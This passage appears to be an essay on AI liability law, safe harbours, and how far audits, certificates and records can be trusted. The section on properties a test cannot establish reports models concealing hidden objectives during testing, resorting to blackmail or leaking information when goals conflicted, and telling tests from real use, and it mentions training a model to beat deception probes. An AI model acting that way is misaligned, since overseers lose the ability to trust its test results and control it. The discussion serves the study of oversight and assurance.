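A breach of a legal duty to log could fill the gap. According to the recitals, courts should presume that a product is defective if EU or national law requires it to have the means to log its operation and it lacks them. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An insulin app would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If it could not log its recommendations as the Act required, the woman could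 rely on the presumption without knowing what the missing log would have contained.

But she can't do so yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The logging duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An insulin app that goes on sale when the Product Liability Directive takes effect will therefore be on sale for almost 20 months before this duty applies.

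A maker may never have to keep logs under the AI Act. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, except that systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. A victim can usually sue for up to ten years after a product reaches the market. An app launched in January 2027 and never redesigned could therefore injure somebody in 2035 without the Act ever having required its maker to keep logs. The injured person would need some other law that required them, such as a national safety rule.

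Even when the logging duty applies, it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect if the company deleted the logs, because the recitals mention only products without the means to log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns whether the product can keep logs. A separate article requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. A company that deletes its logs after a week has broken that duty, but the app itself may still comply with Article 12.

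Six months is also short compared with the three years a victim has to sue once she knows about the damage, the defect and who is liable. If six months is an appropriate period for the product, a company could lawfully delete the log before she has found a lawyer. It would be sensible for the EU to require providers to keep an incident's records longer once somebody reports an injury.

For now, the woman's best hope is the rule on excessive difficulty. The Directive mentions technical complexity as only one source of difficulty, so a court could also consider the missing log. She might have a screenshot, meter readings, or an insulin pen that records each dose as evidence. If her only evidence is her memory of the app recommending 12 units, and the company says it would have recommended four, she may not be able to show that a defect was likely.

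A company that keeps no logs takes some risk, because it has no record with which to dispute a claimant's screenshot of an absurd dose. That risk may not be enough to make companies keep logs, but national parliaments can't add their own presumption for records that never existed, because the Directive forbids them to give claimants more protection than it provides.

### The law that the EU withdrew

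The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosing information and the burden of proof. It would have covered any kind of damage that national fault-based law compensates, so it could have reached discrimination and some financial losses. It would have applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that make it.

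The proposal had two main tools. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and would presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. A court could also presume that a defendant's fault had influenced what the AI did. For this, the claimant had to establish the fault and show that the AI's output caused the damage and that a link between the fault and the output was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the second presumption applied only if that link was excessively difficult to prove.

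The refund agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so a passenger could not have used the proposal to get its logs. But if she had proved by other means that the company negligently stopped testing the agent, the court could have presumed that the lack of testing led to the wrong refusal. The proposal would therefore have helped with many more kinds of loss than the Product Liability Directive does. Its disclosure rule, like the Directive's, covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it would not have helped if nobody had kept logs.

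The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect member states and the European Parliament to agree. Fault-based claims over AI still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

### What regulators presume

The AI Act contains one presumption that lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. It applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model.

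A common approximation for training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

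The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With that notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk despite its size. It must support the argument with evidence, such as test results showing that the model is much weaker than its training suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

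This presumption puts the burden on the party that knows the model best, but it depends on the size of the training run, not on a lack of evidence. The Act presumes that large models need scrutiny, but it does not presume that untested models are dangerous. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations faces the presumption even if it tests its model exhaustively, while one that uses 9 × 10²⁴ and tests nothing does not. The Commission can still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

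The EU treats chemicals much more strictly. Article 5 of REACH, its main chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data about its properties, with more data required for larger quantities. Without a registration, the company can't legally make or sell the substance in the EU, even if it's harmless.

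Ignoring REACH's "no data, no market" rule costs a company far more than ignoring a presumption in court. A company that earns €2 million a year from a substance in the EU loses all of that income until it registers the substance, whereas a presumption costs it money only if somebody suffers harm and sues. But REACH doesn't guarantee good evidence. The agency first checks that a registration file is complete, without judging whether the data are adequate, and later examines only some files in depth. A similar rule for AI would also produce a lot of useless test reports if nobody read them.

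No general AI regulator in the EU, California or Colorado now presumes that an AI system is dangerous because safety evidence is missing. The AI Act will come closest when its high-risk rules start to apply, because a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment and prepare technical documents before it sells a high-risk system. For most of the listed uses, though, the provider will do that assessment itself. Regulators will be able to fine a provider for missing documents, but they won't presume that its system caused harm. Some specialist regulators already go further. An insulin app needs safety evidence before it can be sold in the EU because it is a medical device, whether or not it uses AI.

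### When following a standard counts in an operator's favour

The law can also presume in favour of a company that has produced evidence. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that following these standards gives a presumption of conformity. A regulator can still show that the system breaks the rules, but the provider doesn't have to justify every technical choice from scratch.

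The presumption covers only standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and only the requirements that each standard addresses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not trigger the presumption by itself. Because the standards have been delayed, providers have had little to follow so far.

Complying with the AI Act also doesn't protect a company from liability to an injured customer. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The maker of the insulin app could meet every standard and still have to compensate the woman. Meeting the standards would only make it harder for her to show that the app broke a mandatory safety rule. The Directive does protect a manufacturer if complying with the law made the product defective, but that will seldom be true of an AI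 system that gives bad advice.

### California's weak safe harbour

California considered giving developers much more protection. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a role for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a state agency designates as experts in assessing AI risks. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given civil immunity for harm from an AI model or application if a private body had certified it. The next version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care.

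Neither survived. The final law says that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed under one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A jury can consider the audit but doesn't have to presume anything from it. The burden of proof stays where it was, and a developer with an excellent audit can still lose. American courts already tend to let defendants show that they followed industry standards, so the provision may do little more than prevent arguments over whether the audit is admissible.

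SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO, and failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself create liability. A claimant could still argue under ordinary negligence law that a careful company would have commissioned an audit, but SB 813 gives her no presumption.

Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on January 1, but it will probably take longer to affect court cases. The state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs, and an audit can't follow a standard the agency has not yet identified.

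The legislature also changed the law's definition of an audit. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition covers the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such an audit would give a jury evidence of a company's procedures rather than its agent's performance. IVOs will need expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so the better ones may test performance anyway.

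The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed another draft that had two levels of standards. The lower level was for whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the higher level was for whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. This would have let a jury distinguish a company that did the minimum from one that did much more.

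### Colorado's vanishing presumption

Colorado went further than California in 2024 by passing the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. The law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the law's specific duties, such as carrying out impact assessments, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

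That presumption has no practical effect today, and Colorado is about to abolish it. After delays, the law was due to start on June 30, 2026, but on April 27 a federal court blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state adopted a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay that date.

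Colorado's new AI law removes the duty of reasonable care, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains, so a court can no longer presume that a company has met it. Complying with the new law is also expressly not a defence to breaking any other law. A company that uses AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment must tell people that it does. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the AI's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

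The new law requires developers and deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. The AI Act's minimum for logs is much shorter. The records can include version numbers and lists of changes, but the law doesn't specifically require a log of each decision. Only the attorney general can enforce this duty. A rejected job applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but the new law doesn't entitle her to a presumption if the employer's records are missing.

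Other states have also had trouble passing presumptions of care. Virginia's legislature approved one in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill. Connecticut's Senate passed a bill with a similar presumption in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

Texas has a narrower rule in its AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law mainly prohibits a few intentional abuses, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including adversarial testing. This reduces the risk that a company will avoid testing because the results could be used against it.

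### When a safe harbour makes people safer

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it can offset the legal risk a company takes when it documents its system's weaknesses. A safe harbour also specifies what a small company has to do, which a general duty of reasonable care does not.

Companies may do only what the standard requires. Suppose an agent causes £100,000 of harm a year. A standard requires a safeguard that costs £20,000 and prevents £30,000 of that harm. Another safeguard, not in the standard, costs £25,000 and prevents a further £40,000. If victims recover all their losses, the company saves money by buying both. But if meeting the standard gives it complete immunity, it will buy only the first, and the remaining harm will be £70,000 a year instead of £30,000.

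The result is different if victims rarely win. If they recover only a quarter of their losses, the company expects to pay £25,000 a year without any safeguards. The first safeguard would save it £7,500 and the second £10,000, so it buys neither. If the first safeguard brings immunity, the company can spend £20,000 on it to avoid the whole £25,000, and harm falls from £100,000 to £70,000.

Immunity therefore reduces harm in this example when liability is weak and increases it when liability is strong. Liability for AI is often weak today because victims have trouble getting evidence. But a good presumption against companies with missing records would strengthen liability, which would weaken the case for immunity. A legislature that wants both this presumption and protection for companies that meet the standard should make the protection much weaker than immunity.

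A rebuttable presumption of care is a reasonable compromise if claimants can overcome it in practice. In the first example, the company would still buy the second safeguard if more than 62.5% of valid claims succeeded despite the presumption. If the presumption defeated most valid claims, it would have much the same effect as immunity.

The quality of the standard matters too. AI companies know the technology best and want a say in the rules, so legislators can't easily keep them out of the drafting. SB 813 requires working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose each other's weak proposals, but they all benefit from a standard that is cheap to meet. A standard that was demanding when written can also become too weak within a year as agents gain new abilities.

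Legislators can reduce these risks by limiting what the safe harbour covers. A 2021 Connecticut cybersecurity law protects companies that follow a recognised security framework from punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Victims of a data breach can still seek compensation. A similar rule for AI could apply only if the company had tested the version that caused the harm, which would mean retesting after an update. The company would then have a reason to keep its evidence current, and a weak standard would not prevent an injured person from getting compensation.

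## Whether auditors, certificates and records can be trusted

A tender condition, a premium discount and a safe harbour all reward a company for having evidence, so they also reward evidence that only looks good. Suppose the refund company's agent wrongly pays far more fraudsters than its customers would accept. The company can still assemble a reassuring file by hiring an assurer known to be lenient, getting a certificate for its procedures without anyone testing the agent, or citing a test that could not have revealed the problem. Its lawyers can also keep the file reassuring by advising staff not to write down what they found.

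Each of these failures needs its own remedy, because a more independent assurer will still miss a fault that the test can't detect, and a better test doesn't help if nobody records the result.

### When the operator chooses its auditor

An assurer who hopes to work for the refund company again next year has a reason to write a favorable report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

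Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a fresh certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

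The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system and let the rest go on hiring their own auditors. Under the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

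Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

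The reforms cut false readings of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had never acted on them.

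The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on each other, and a simple calculation supports this. If a false report would bring an assurer £50,000 in future profit from a grateful client, and a repeat test has a 20% chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to exceed £250,000 to deter the assurer. If someone other than the client assigns the assurer, the client's gratitude is worth much less, so a smaller penalty is enough. Assigning assurers isn't enough by itself, because an assurer whose fee doesn't cover the cost of testing will still be tempted to invent the results.

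Several transport authorities could copy this system by paying into a shared fund that picks the assurer and has a second assurer repeat a fifth of the tests. This would cost more than letting the company choose its own assurer, as it did in Gujarat, where the flat fee was almost double the usual price. Repeat tests would also need more preparation than they did for chimneys, because the company would have to keep the tested version of its agent available. It is also harder to prove that an assurer was too generous in calling human oversight "adequate" than that it invented a pollution reading.

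### What a safety certificate predicts

An honest auditor can certify something that has little to do with safety. Certificates for management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are prone to this problem because they cover an organisation's procedures. That standard is too recent for anyone to have studied its long-term effects, but OHSAS 18001, a similar standard for managing health and safety at work, has a much longer record.

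Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones were more likely to seek safety management certification. This selection effect would exist even if certification changed nothing. To isolate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces to similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and reduced cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

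Suppose, using invented numbers, that workplaces that later get certified start with 9 injuries a year each and other workplaces have 10. After certification, the first group falls to 7.2 and the second stays at 10. Certified workplaces now have 2.8 fewer injuries a year than the others. Selection accounts for 1 of these, because that gap existed before certification, and improvement accounts for the other 1.8.

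A Danish study of the same kind of certification also found that adopters were already safer, but not that certification made them safer. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so certification itself seems to have added almost nothing. The number of reportable accidents of all kinds didn't fall either. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that some workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the certificate, a benefit that their comparison would not credit to certification.

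*Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* reviews other research, which is similarly divided between studies that found better safety and studies that found no reliable effect. It is therefore fairly safe to treat a certificate as a sign of a better-than-average workplace, but much less safe to assume that getting one makes a bad workplace good.

An insurer can use a certificate even if it only identifies operators who were already careful. If certified operators have 14% fewer losses, the insurer can charge them less without knowing why. A public buyer that wants to improve its suppliers needs the certificate to change what they do, and requiring one may also make it less useful for identifying careful operators. Suppose 40 careful operators have expected losses of $30,000 a year each and 60 careless ones have expected losses of $90,000 each. If only the careful operators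 get certified, the average expected loss among certified operators is $30,000. If a large buyer then requires the certificate, and 40 careless operators get one without changing anything else, that average rises to $60,000, and an insurer's discount based on the earlier figure would be far too large.

The workplace studies were possible only because government bodies and insurers had counted injuries for years. Nobody keeps comparable counts of AI agents' mistakes, so buyers can't learn whether certified suppliers are any safer unless they also ask for error rates.

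### Properties that a test cannot establish

Error rates are useful for many risks, but not all. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model that conceals its goal during every test leaves the same record as a model without one.

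Suppose an assurer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Assume also that a model without one passes every test. If a model with a hidden objective also passes every test, the assurer's estimate should still be 5% after 3,000 clean tests, or after 3 million. But if such a model failed one test in every 1,000 on average, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. Passing all 3,000 would then lower the assurer's estimate to about 0.3%.

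A clean test result is therefore informative only if a dangerous model would sometimes fail the test, and nobody knows how often a model with a hidden objective would fail. Experiments cited by Seth and Sankarapu give some reason to worry. In them, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could distinguish tests from real use.

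Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing is sufficient for many other claims, such as claims about whether a model has a particular capability, whether its bias is within certain limits, or how well it copes with specified disturbances. The refund agent's rate of wrong payments is this kind of claim, as long as the agent treats test cases the same way as real ones. Seth and Sankarapu single out Singapore's AI Verify testing framework for praise because it breaks broad principles down into specific tests and questions.

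They also compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents seem to require with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of the seven cases they examined most closely, evaluators were unable to check at least one type of claim. The comparison is only a rough guide, because they checked just four of the 21 documents against the official legal text, relied on secondary sources for the rest, and had to judge for themselves what access evaluators can reasonably expect.

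Evidence from inside the model could help. One technique is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In one set of experiments, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem if deception is rare. If 100 answers in 100,000 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 999 honest answers, so more than nine alarms in ten will be false.

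Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supplies a probe and two other kinds of internal evidence, and an independent evaluator reproduces all three inside a secure computing environment. They think this is feasible today for probes on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the full set of checks on the largest models. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the pilot might fail. If it does, they say, governments should ask developers to prove less instead of accepting weaker proof.

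In the meantime, a buyer can restrict what a model does, whatever its objectives. The £200 cap on automatic refunds limits the loss from any single payment, and an assurer can easily test it. Responding to a related argument, Seth and Sankarapu say that such controls address a different question from evidence about the model itself. They are right, but for a refund agent, the question that controls address is usually the one that matters. The distinction is more important for developers of the most advanced models, because a simple spending cap wouldn't contain a model that can break into other computer systems.

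An impossible requirement would do harm in procurement, insurance or regulation. If a tender required proof that a model had no hidden objective, bidders would submit certificates that didn't prove it. An insurer that gave a discount for such a certificate would undercharge for the risk. And no developer could yet rebut a regulatory presumption that its model had a hidden objective.

### How lawyers keep findings out of the file

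Some evidence is missing because a lawyer advised against creating it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical experts who investigate an incident, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings from anyone who sues it.

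For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what happens after a cyberattack. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". These interviews can't establish how common the practices are across the industry, but the researchers spoke to lawyers at 70% of the firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers.

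When investigators do write a report, lawyers often edit it. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a particular server described as vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an expert suggests nine improvements and the company makes three, the list will help anyone who sues after the next attack. Several lawyers said oral advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave, technical details are hard to remember, and an IT department can't use a conversation to persuade its directors to pay for better security.

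Insurers helped create this system. Many cyber policies give customers an emergency number that goes straight to a law firm, and insurers keep panels of approved firms that handle large numbers of incidents at low hourly rates. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to insist that investigators write no final report. The lawyers often choose the investigators, who therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep them happy. Having no report may save the insurer money in a lawsuit, but the insurer also loses information it needs to work out which safeguards prevent losses.

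The reports that do get written may be misleading as a group. Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to ask for a report if the client's security had been very poor, and reports were more likely when an attack had succeeded despite good security. Suppose ten of an insurer's clients have incidents, five with good security and five with poor security. If lawyers ask for reports on four of the clients with good security and one of those with poor security, 80% of the reports will describe a company with good security. An insurer that relied on them could conclude that good security makes little difference.

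Courts have contributed to the problem by making privilege less certain. Many lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they had become more reluctant to commission reports after judges ordered companies to hand over such reports in two cases, involving the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's. One said that about 75% of investigations used to produce a written report and that fewer than 25% now did. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) reports that courts have kept narrowing the protection since then, and warns that a company may lose privilege over a report by sharing it with its insurer.

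Lawyers also tone down security assessments done before any attack, which privilege usually doesn't cover. One lawyer told an assessor to leave a damning report as a draft. Most people the researchers interviewed still doubted that fear of lawsuits stops many companies from checking their security, since preventing an attack is worth much more to companies than avoiding an awkward document.

Companies that run AI agents have the same reasons to avoid written findings. A legal duty to keep logs would only partly help. The refund company's logs could show that its agent paid 40 fraudsters, but not whether staff had worried about the agent for months or what an expert told them to fix. A presumption against companies with missing records wouldn't fill this gap unless the law also required companies to write incident reports.

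Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting material produced in an incident investigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, the refund company might have to disclose its logs, the model version and the number of wrong payments, while an expert's frank recommendations stayed confidential. A passenger who sued would lose access to the most damaging document, but at present that document may not exist, and under this rule the company could at least learn from it.

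### Illinois, California and levels of assurance

Illinois, California and a group of AI researchers have each produced rules or proposals for better audits. These rules and proposals focus on the audits' independence and depth, and do much less to address the limits of tests.

| Remedy | Lenient auditors | Certificates for paperwork | Limits of tests | Unwritten findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Act | Partly | Very little | No | Partly |
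| California's AB 1405 | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI Assurance Levels | Partly, through separate safeguards | Yes | Only at levels not yet feasible, if at all | Partly |

Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of advanced AI when Governor JB Pritzker signed a safety law on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as otherwise very similar to those in California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

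The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The refund company would be exempt, though the developer of its model might not be. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

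These rules are weaker than the reforms in Gujarat. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it after a critical report, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The ban on paying for a particular result is sensible, but the auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

A clean report from the Illinois audit may also be weak evidence that a developer's models are safe. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, but the developer sets its own thresholds. A developer could therefore get a clean report by following a lax framework. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail,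 which may reveal some weaknesses, but doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe.

The audit also does not solve the problem of hidden objectives. The catastrophic risks the Act covers include a model that evades its developer's control. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised in its framework, even if those tests would have missed a model that behaved well only while being tested.

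The Act does more about missing records. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report violations. But an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Act does not require a written analysis of the causes, so a developer's lawyers can still advise against writing one.

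The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report, so readers will at least learn about material departures from the Act's requirements, unless the developer can justify redacting them. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This is small for the companies the rule covers, since $3 million is at most 0.6% of any such company's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

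California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. A buyer could look up an auditor before relying on its report. But Gujarat certified its auditors and could strike them off, and they still filed false readings. Registration is useful mainly if somebody checks a sample of the auditors' work and removes the dishonest ones. AB 1405 also can't make an operator record what its own staff found. Unlike Illinois's Act, it is relevant to small operators, because the register could include auditors who test refund agents as well as those who examine the largest developers.

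Readers often can't tell how deep an audit went, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. They consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

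Stating an audit's level would make it harder to pass off a document review as a thorough investigation. An insurer could, for instance, refuse discounts for audits below level 2. Deeper audits would also reduce the harm from findings that are never written down, because auditors could interview staff and read internal records instead of relying on a final report. Lawyers could still object to some requests for interviews or records, and staff may be less frank if they expect their answers to reach a court.

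At level 4, an auditor should be able to rule out significant deception by the company, but not necessarily by the model, because an honest developer may not know that its model has a hidden objective. Auditors would need better ways of examining a model's internals as well as more access to the company.

The levels don't guarantee independence either, so Brundage and colleagues recommend separate safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Gujarat's central fund is an obvious model. Some contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI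 systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but stricter independence rules would constrain those organisations too.

They would also like governments to support an "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. If it repeated a random sample of their tests as well as reviewing their files, it could do for AI audits what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

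## How the three instruments act together on one operator

Deeper audits and repeat tests cost more, so operators need a stronger reason to pay for them. Several proposals would create one by linking the three instruments. A presumption against operators without evidence would raise their expected liability, so more of them would want insurance. Insurers would require evidence before selling a policy, and the operators' customers would require both the evidence and proof of insurance.

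### Proposals that rely on the chain

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper about tracing blame for harm from AI, describes a "virtuous cycle" that starts with clear legal standards. The paper's criteria rely on documents about how a system pursues its goals and what safeguards it has. Insurers could use the same documents to set premiums. They could also run their own audits and refuse to cover unsafe designs.

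Brundage and colleagues recommend that public contracts require developers of the most advanced AI to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, under either a specialised or a general policy. They also recommend that governments require audits before buying AI, especially for health and defence. They argue that once it is clear who bears the losses, businesses will have a financial reason to prefer audited models, and developers will get audits to win those customers. According to Resaro, Partnership on AI also wants governments to put assurance requirements in their purchasing rules and to speed up the development of AI insurance.

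*Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Fortune 1000 companies are already adding AI insurance requirements to their supplier contracts, with clauses that name risks such as discrimination and copyright infringement. Dawson's firm, Armilla, sells this insurance and so gains from the trend. If the practice is widespread, it could reach operators that never sell to government.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It proposes a digital certificate for each deployment of a high-risk AI system. The system would get a score from 0 to 100 on each of five measures, including human control and the quality of its records, and would fail if any score fell below a set threshold. Insurers, buyers and regulators would all check the same certificate. Saparning writes that a system without one would be "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable".

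The conclusion follows only if customers, lenders or the law require insurance. An uninsured car can still be driven, and CSIS notes that every US state except New Hampshire eventually made drivers carry liability insurance. States would hardly have needed to do so if driving uninsured had been impractical.

### What each link needs

A presumption raises expected liability only if the injured person has a legal claim and brings it against an operator that can pay. Liability creates demand for insurance mainly among operators that can't comfortably bear the loss. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captive insurers, so they may never need to satisfy an outside underwriter.

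Insurers will demand evidence of safety only if safety saves them money, and Trout warns that a liability insurer sometimes saves more by spending on lawyers than on safety. He proposes transparency rules and clearer liability, including liability without proof of negligence for some catastrophes. His main precedent is American workers' compensation. After laws in the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. But lawmakers also made this insurance compulsory, as Trout and colleagues mention. The precedent is therefore better evidence for compulsory insurance than for a system in which operators can choose not to insure.

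Insurers must also be able to tell good evidence from bad. Trout argues that insurance can restrain AI companies even when it is crudely priced, because premiums rise with the scale of the business. A refund company whose agent handles twice as many conversations might pay twice as much. That would discourage reckless growth but give the company no reason to test its agent.

If the presumption, the demand for insurance and the insurer's demand for evidence each work on 80% of operators independently, all three work on only 51%. A buyer can avoid this problem by demanding an audit without waiting for courts or insurers, but somebody still has to check that the supplier had one.

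### One company's decision

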